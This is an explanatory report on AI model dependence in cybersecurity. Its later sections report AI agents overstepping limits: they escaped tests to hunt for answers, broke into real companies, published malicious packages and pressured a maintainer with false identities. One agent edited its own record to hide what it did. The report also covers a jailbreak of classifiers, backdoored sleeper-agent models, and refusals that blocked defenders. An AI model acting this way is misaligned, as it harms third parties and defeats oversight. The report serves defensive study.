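Insurers care because they have to pay for the bad year. Suppose an insurer owes $1 million for each firm that fails. Its average cost is $1 million a year in every column. If the firms are independent, no more than four fail in 99.7% of years, so $4 million is nearly always enough. If they all rely on one vendor, the insurer needs $100 million for the bad year. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a loss expected once in 200 years, so this insurer would have to hold 25 times as much for the same average loss. It would probably charge more or refuse to cover failures at shared vendors.

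Governments care about shared failures because they can harm each firm more than failing alone would. If one hospital's computers stop working, ambulances can take patients to another, but not if every hospital in the region has the same problem. Governments also worry about attacks on shared providers. The Cyber Safety Review Board described cloud providers as one of the most important critical infrastructure industries, because an attacker who compromises one can quickly get into a position to reach its customers' data or networks. The EU and the UK have since begun to place legal duties on some technology providers.

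The example also shows how much safer a shared vendor has to be to make up for the risk of firms failing together. Suppose it halves each firm's chance of failure to 0.5%. The average across the 100 firms falls to one failure every two years, and each firm is right to sign up. But if a firm loses more than twice as much when they all fail together as when it fails alone, the 100 firms together lose more on average than they did when they were independent.

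### How many security products share an AI model

A firm that buys products from four vendors may still rely on one AI model if all four build on it. Suppose the vendors in the example share a model that has its own 1% chance each year of failing and disabling all their products. The chance that all 100 firms fail in the same year then rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 100, nearly the same as with a single vendor.

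There seems to be no public count of how many security products depend on the same few models. The closest evidence in the earlier cases is Isbarov and colleagues' count of automated jobs on GitHub, where references to Anthropic's agent were nearly 14 times as common as references to OpenAI's. The count mostly covers coding agents in public projects, so the market for commercial security products may be quite different.

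In IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*, Sahil Agarwal, who runs the AI security company Enkrypt AI, cites the CrowdStrike outage as a warning to organisations that depend on outside AI models. He recommends using several vendors and says customers should ideally be able to switch "in a matter of seconds".

A switch that fast would be useful in an outage, but the new model might not work as well. In the P2Patch tests of automated repair, human reviewers rejected far more patches from one model than from another. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Customers would need to test the replacement on their own work beforehand and ask each vendor which model its product uses and whether the backup runs on a different one.

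## The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, organisations lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the US government restricted who could use them, although both models still worked. The CrowdStrike outage and the Microsoft key theft, by contrast, both began with mistakes at the vendor.

### Three related models

Project Glasswing began with the model Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. According to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*, the new members included the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a government body.

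A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests to it and blocked those that might help an attacker. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, because a defender looking for a flaw often asks for the same thing as an attacker.

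| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Intended users | Glasswing members | Glasswing members | General public |
| After the order of 12 June | Some members kept it, others reportedly lost it | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| Return | Unclear | Some US organisations after 26 June, others later | 1 July |

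### The order and the return of access

An order from the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. It arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Export rules can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so the ban covered foreign employees of American companies, including Anthropic's own.

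Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business, so customers had at most that much warning. The National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The Commerce Department did not say how many there were or how it had chosen them, GovCon Wire reports. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 19 days after the shutdown.

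Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for the models (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. These requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Within days, some users complained of worse performance, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A customer who had tested Fable 5 before the shutdown therefore needed to test it again.

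It is less clear whether foreign Glasswing members regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to restore the model to more members at home and abroad. In a one-line update the next day, it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not specify whether every member had it.

### Why the government acted

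According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

News reports suggest another reason. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given access to a Korean company suspected of ties to China, then quickly revoked it. According to that report, the government had been considering export controls for weeks.

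A ban on foreigners makes more sense as a response to spying than to a jailbreak, which criminals in the United States could use just as easily. But the main technical change before the government lifted the controls was the classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Concerns about spying and the jailbreak probably both played a part.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that a policy of recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

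Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they do not show what a broader jailbreak could unlock. Fable 5 contains the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities.

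The speed of the release gave officials another reason for caution. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to make such abilities generally available. Seven days later, it released Fable 5. But Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US and UK governments, and it wrote that US government researchers found both the old and new versions extremely strong.

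The withdrawal was worthwhile only if attackers lost more than defenders did. For Fable 5, attackers probably lost little, unless someone was close to a universal jailbreak. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations for defensive work, so cutting them all off made sense only if the government thought one of them might leak access but could not tell which.

### Who lost access

Reports conflict about Mythos Preview. The order did not name it, and Anthropic wrote that its other models were unaffected. Bloomberg found that some early Glasswing members could still use it. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed this on the record, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* adds, citing anonymous sources, that banks were among the other members with access.

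The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, lost access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by heise online. The Korea Times reports that KISA, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom, which had joined less than two weeks earlier, lost access too. On 14 June, an official at South Korea's science ministry said the ministry was still investigating the facts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*.

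Anthropic may have let early American members keep Mythos Preview but cut off foreign ones as a precaution. Alternatively, some newer members may have had permission to join but not yet met the security requirements. If the first explanation is right, some organisations lost a model that the order did not cover.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites an unnamed source who said some analysts had received notice that they would lose access. A second source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under separate arrangements. The NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access because they had obtained it through Glasswing.

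The NSA's use of the model was already at risk. In February, the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department from using any Anthropic product, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos in April.

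### Effects on defensive work

No public account seems to describe a specific attack that succeeded, or a specific fix that came late, because of the shutdown. The NSA's red teams are the closest example, but Defense One reports only that the change could disrupt some of the agency's work. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* claims that the order "inevitably disrupted" South Korea's response to cyber threats, but gives no example.

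IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that security teams without access switched to Opus 4.8. The article confuses the Mythos models in places, so its account is weak evidence. If the account is true, it suggests that much of the work continued with a less capable tool.

Organisations rarely disclose gaps in their defences, so some may have suffered harm that never became public. But the harm was probably modest, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few customers could have come to depend on them. Members who lost Mythos Preview may have been affected more, especially if they had planned their work around it.

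The type of work also limited the damage. Glasswing members mainly searched for flaws, and a flaw that has been in a program for ten years will probably still be there in three weeks. Maintainers still had thousands of earlier findings to deal with. Alert triage is more urgent because an intruder may steal data within hours. A similar order could therefore do much more damage to an organisation that had used one model for triage for years and no longer employed enough analysts to do the work without it.

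### What customers could have foreseen

Neither a security audit of Anthropic nor its uptime record would have warned customers of the order. Once it came, most could only wait while the company negotiated with the government. A contract would have helped little, since a vendor has to obey a lawful order whatever it has promised its customers. TechRadar notes that US legislators have also renewed talk of an AI "kill switch".

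Earlier in 2026, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. A careful Glasswing member might have taken this as a warning that its own access depended on politics. Customers of Fable 5 had much less reason to expect trouble, because Anthropic sold it as the version that was safe for everyone.

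Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5. The National Law Review warns that business software can send requests to a model through another supplier, or automatically adopt the newest version. It advises companies to trace these connections and check which model each one uses, including any backup. A company could do this before an outage. Fixing the model version would also stop a supplier from switching to a new model unnoticed.

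### Choosing a fallback

The easiest fallback is an older model from the same vendor. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout June, and customers could switch to it without a new contract. But it is much weaker at some security tasks. According to Anthropic's figures, as reported by devtake, Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive security skill, while Mythos Preview scored 69% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%.

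Suppose an organisation uses Mythos 5 all year except for a 19-day outage, about 5% of the year. If its results matched the ExploitBench scores, using Opus 4.8 during the outage would cut the year's output by about 2.5%, compared with 5% if it stopped work. Either loss is tolerable in a search for old flaws. The yearly average is misleading for intrusion detection, because an attacker who knows about the outage can strike during it.

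An older model from the same vendor doesn't help if the customer has to stop using that vendor altogether, as the Pentagon's February decision required. A second vendor solves that problem but may be subject to the same government. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, and released the model more widely in July. An organisation that had planned to switch from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's could have been unable to use either.

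The table compares four fallbacks for an organisation that normally uses Anthropic's newest model. It assumes that restrictions on new models leave older ones unrestricted, as the June order did.

| Fallback | If the government restricts one model | If the customer must drop Anthropic | If the government restricts all the newest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Anthropic model | Available | Unavailable | Available |
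| Newest model from a second US vendor | Available | Available | Unavailable |
| Older model from a second US vendor | Available | Available | Available |
| Manual work | Available but slow | Available but slow | Available but slow |

An older model from a second vendor covers the most cases without giving up automation, though it is probably weaker than the model it replaces. It also takes more preparation, because the customer needs another contract, has to adapt its software and must trust another company with its code or logs. The National Law Review advises companies to check whether their promises to customers, data rules and testing procedures allow a substitute before they send work to it. That review could easily take longer than the 19-day outage, so it is best done in advance.

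A broader order could bar foreign customers from every model hosted by a US company. Those customers would then need a model hosted by a company in another country, a model on their own machines, or people who could do the work by hand.

Manual work cannot match the volume of an AI search for flaws, but it does not have to during an outage, because an organisation could postpone new searches and move its staff to live alerts and the most serious unfixed flaws. It could test whether it has enough staff for this by switching off its main model for a day and having them handle real alerts.

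## Hugging Face's July 2026 breach and the case for self-hosted defensive models

In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face had to switch models while investigating a break-in. It had access to the hosted models it wanted to use, but their safeguards blocked the work. The month before, customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had lost access to those models entirely.

### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the attack

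Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in this process, then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. The company discovered the intrusion by connecting several signals that its language model had picked out while triaging security alerts.

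The security team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. An analyst who spent two minutes on each would need about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks.

The team first tried frontier models through their providers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help, the team reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

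*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a longer timeline that the company published later. GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models also helped decipher most of the code the intruder had encrypted. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and were looking for the test's answers. By then, Hugging Face had dealt with much of the damage. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it already had.

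This was a good but imperfect result for AI-assisted defence. The recovered actions run from 9 to 13 July, so the agents were active for more than four days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend response was too slow. An intruder looking for customer data could have done far more harm in that time.

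Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it benefits from stories that make them look useful, and it did not name the hosted models that failed. But OpenAI, which had little reason to flatter the company, confirmed that Hugging Face was already using its own open models for the investigation when the two teams made contact.

### Verified access as a remedy for refusals

Like Fable 5's classifiers, the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face could not reliably distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. Loosening them for everyone would help attackers too. Under a trusted-access programme, the provider instead checks who the customer is and relaxes the safeguards only for those it approves.

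OpenAI responded to the incident by admitting Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraging other defenders to apply. Martin, a reporter at Recorded Future News, writes that members can use OpenAI's frontier models without the restrictive filters. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Verified access is the better remedy for refusals, since an anonymous attacker still faces the full safeguards. But it has to be in place before an incident. Hugging Face got verified access only after it had finished much of its analysis, and an organisation that applied during an attack might wait days for a decision. Approved accounts are also worth stealing, because they give the thief a model with fewer safeguards.

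Vetting doesn't protect a customer from losing the model either. Anthropic had vetted the Glasswing members who used Mythos 5, and the June order cut them all off.

Restricted models seem to help the organisations that get them. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news article, reproduces a post about a paper on 13 large US companies in Project Glasswing. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the members, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company it chose.

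### What self-hosting removes and what it leaves

A self-hosted model runs on machines the customer controls, which removes the provider's power over it. But the model still processes hostile text, and somebody else still made it.

| Risk | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|
| The provider's safeguards block defensive work | Removed, though the model may still refuse some requests |
| The vendor or a government withdraws the model | Mostly removed, because existing copies keep working |
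| Sensitive logs leave the premises | Removed if the machines are on the premises |
| Prompt injection | Remains |
| Someone compromises the supplier | Remains, with different suppliers |
| The model makes a mistake or takes a wrong action | Remains, and a weaker model may make more mistakes |

A self-hosted model can still refuse requests because developers also train refusals into the model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that the model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during 10 tasks that involved building an exploit. Defenders may therefore get different answers depending on how they word a request. They can also alter the model to remove its refusals, as can attackers.

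Self-hosting a model considerably improves privacy during an investigation. Hugging Face's logs referred to stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked, and using a hosted model would have meant sending those logs to a third party. An organisation that runs its own model on a rented server loses some of this privacy.

Prompt injection may be a greater problem for a self-hosted model because attackers can download the same model and practise in private until they find text that misleads it. A hosted model's provider might notice repeated attempts and block the account.

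CAISI's results on this are fairly encouraging for GLM-5.2. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none took over an agent running the model. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. The choice of model makes a large difference, since CAISI found in 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. None of these results measure how well a model resists instructions hidden in security logs.

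### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because there were fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

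Newer open-weight models have improved on GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, later estimated a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

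The difference looks smaller in another test. According to Mediafax, citing a report in WIRED, the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only through a restricted programme achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder network, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

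A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported on 1 December that those two OpenAI models had broken into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July breach, never broke in. AISI planned to test other developers' models later, so this result does not show how an open-weight model would perform.

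All of these tests measure skill at attacking, but Hugging Face needed a model that could read logs. GLM-5.2 did that well enough even though CAISI gave it only 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The gap probably matters more to an organisation searching its software for new flaws. For log analysis, defenders would learn more from trying a model on their own past incidents than from the published estimates.

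### Hardware and staff

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, using eight bits of memory for each of the model's parameters. At that precision, a model with 700 billion parameters would take up about 700 gigabytes before processing any text. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, which would be enough.

Cheaper equipment may also work. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop machines, can run GLM-5.2. Together they have 512 gigabytes of memory, so a model of the size in the example would need further compression, which can make it less accurate. It would also run more slowly than on a large server, and speed matters during an attack.

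If a suitable chip rents for $4 an hour, a server with eight chips would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. Renting it for a three-day incident would cost about $2,300, so an organisation that needs the model only as a fallback could rent a server just for practice runs and emergencies. However, its cloud provider might not have a server free when an incident occurs. The organisation would also need a separate cloud account, because an intruder who controlled the main one could watch the investigation or shut it down.

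AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, the closed model it resembled. But AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices for hosted use. A company running its own server pays for it even when it is idle.

The organisation also needs staff to maintain the model and analysts who can tell when its account of an attack is wrong. Hugging Face had people with these skills because working with AI models is its business. A hospital or a town council probably lacks such people, and might do better to pay a security company to keep a model ready for it. But if many organisations chose the same company, that company could run short of machines and staff in a widespread attack.

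### Smaller and specialised models

Some tasks need much less hardware. In April 2025, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, an open-weight security model with about 8 billion parameters, made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on cybersecurity text. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so a single good graphics card can run it.

Cisco's researchers reported that it matched the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on some security tests. That is a good result for such a small model, but the two models it matched date from 2024. Pandey and Bhujang also easily misled GPT-4o-mini with text in log entries, so matching its knowledge of security does not ensure that a model will resist attack.

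A small model seems best suited to narrow jobs that people can check, such as sorting alerts or explaining a command. Reconstructing an attack from thousands of actions requires keeping track of much more at once. An organisation could use a small model every day and keep a large one for emergencies, although it would have to test and maintain both.

General-purpose models can also run on modest hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, can run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It is older and weaker than GLM-5.2, but it might suit an organisation that cannot use a Chinese model.

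### Who made the model and what it might hide

Self-hosting replaces dependence on a model's provider with dependence on its developer, whoever distributes its files, and the software that runs the model, each of which can fail separately.

A model file can contain ordinary malware. In early 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Some could give an attacker control of a computer as soon as someone loaded the model. Newer file formats that store only the model's weights avoid this problem, so defenders can require them.

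The July breach also showed that self-hosting can itself depend on Hugging Face, where many people get their open-weight models. Even CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from there. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. But Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into such findings, since an intruder may have been able to change something without doing so. Users can check a downloaded file by comparing its hash with one the developer publishes elsewhere.

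A hash cannot show what a model learned in training. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

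In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported on tests of the widely used DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model. When its researchers asked for ordinary code, about 19% of the results had security flaws. The figure rose to about 27% when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, which has nothing to do with how the code should work. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and had no proof of deliberate sabotage.

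Defenders cannot easily rule out such triggers. Official evaluations measure other things, such as how capable a model is, whether it refuses harmful requests and how easily outsiders can take it over. None of the tests in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 searched for hidden behaviour. Closed models may have hidden behaviour too, and their customers are even less likely to find it because they cannot inspect the parameters.

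Isolating the model, as with a scanner, limits what it can steal or send out, but it could still omit part of an attack from its report. Running a second model from another developer on the same logs might reveal the omission, unless both models have the same weakness. The Decoder raises the possibility that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on other models' outputs, a method called distillation. A model trained this way may pick up some of those models' mistakes.

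### Possible US restrictions on open weights

A government can also make a self-hosted model harder to use. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that the US was considering a ban on open-weight AI. (The article's headline also credits GLM-5.2 with containing the attack, but Hugging Face describes using it only to analyse what had happened.) A ban would reverse the July 2025 policy in the White House's *AI Action Plan*, which encouraged companies to release open-weight models.

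The case for restrictions is that nobody can take back an open-weight model. Once its developer has published it, AISI points out, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, according to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He considered GLM-5.3 roughly as dangerous, and it had been public for more than a month with little visible harm. After the wave of serious flaws disclosed in October, he largely kept this view but admitted he was nervous about it. A month is a short time to judge by, since attackers may hide their attacks and victims may take much longer to notice them.

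A ban on using models that are already public would be hard to justify on these grounds, because criminals would ignore it and companies in Hugging Face's position would have to obey. Restricting future releases makes more sense, but the US cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. It could stop American organisations from using one, and several US agencies and states banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025.

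A defender that plans to rely on GLM-5.2 should know whether its contracts and regulators allow a Chinese model, and have a replacement ready in case the rules change. Its existing copy would keep working after a ban but might no longer be legal to use.

### What a tested fallback would contain

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". It had little time to do this itself with GLM-5.2, which came out less than four weeks before the attack. A fallback for the same kind of investigation would need at least the following:

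1. **A saved copy of the model and the software that runs it.** The organisation records their hashes and keeps them somewhere an intruder on its main network cannot reach.
2. **Machines to run it on.** These can be its own or rented, but they need separate passwords and enough memory for the chosen model.
3. **Restricted permissions.** The model reads copies of the logs, with no internet connection and no power to change the systems under investigation.
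4. **People who can operate it.** At least two should know how, and someone should be on call at weekends.
5. **Approved access to a hosted model.** An application to a trusted-access programme costs little when there is no emergency, and gives the team a stronger model if the provider is available and the logs are safe to share.
6. **A manual procedure.** Analysts need a way to choose which events to read first if neither model works.

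The organisation would then test all of this on records from an old attack that its analysts understand. The records should include the real commands and exploit code, because a cleaned-up sample would not show whether the model refuses to analyse them. Testers should also plant instructions in the logs telling the model to ignore certain events.

The team can compare the model's account with the known events, but an overall score is not enough. A model that identifies 49 of 50 stolen credentials scores 98%, but the one it missed could let the intruder back in, much as a credential that Aqua failed to revoke did in the Trivy case. It would be safer to have ordinary software search the logs for stolen credentials as well, and to replace any that either method finds.

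An organisation should repeat the test when it changes its model, and perhaps every few months even if it does not. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks of Hugging Face's investigation, and GLM-5.3 followed soon after. An organisation need not adopt each new release, because its staff may do better during an attack with an older model they know how to use than with a stronger one they have never tried. It should still check that the older model can handle attackers' current methods.

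## AI agents that exceed their authority during security work

An AI agent that is available and working well can still do something nobody authorised. The models behind the Hugging Face breach did this during a test, and AI companies and the UK's AISI have since reported several similar cases. A tested fallback keeps a defence running when the main model is unavailable, but it does little about unauthorised actions.

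An agent can harm its owner in three ways. It can exceed its task, pursuing its owner's goal through steps the owner would have forbidden. It can commit sabotage, deliberately working against the owner. Or it can contain a planted trigger, behaving normally until a particular input appears. Tests in 2026 produced many examples of agents exceeding their tasks. Researchers have planted triggers in models to study how such triggers work. There seems to be no confirmed case of sabotage by a defensive tool in use.

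### Test runs that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its public models to measure what the underlying models could do.

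Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that stayed on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which exposed credentials that the agent used to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

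Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This figure is not a reliable failure rate, partly because the search missed some transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

At first, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic revised that view and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

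Anthropic now blames recklessness and reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion let the task continue. It still thinks isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents. Clearer instructions might also have helped, at least with some models. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

### AISI's July incident

AISI had a similar incident in late July, during 122 test runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions specified which networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but not how the agents could use the internet.

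In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used false identities to pressure the maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that people rather than technical barriers had stopped them.

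Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate incidents. Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online.

A mistake in some of the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed agents toward forbidden ones. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

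AISI investigated the causes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Its researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edit did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

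Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually likely to exceed its authority. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a newer or stronger model from the same vendor will stay within its limits as well as the one it replaces.

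### Out-of-scope attacks in simulation

After its July incident, AISI built a simulation in which an agent could attack outside software projects without reaching real ones. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the results for three OpenAI models, again with the filters off. The task was a difficult security challenge that did not call for attacking anyone outside it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra still completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 completed none.

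AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. The same mistake could easily happen at a company whose agent works overnight, when nobody is there to answer. The system would be safer if it treated silence or an automatic reply as a refusal.

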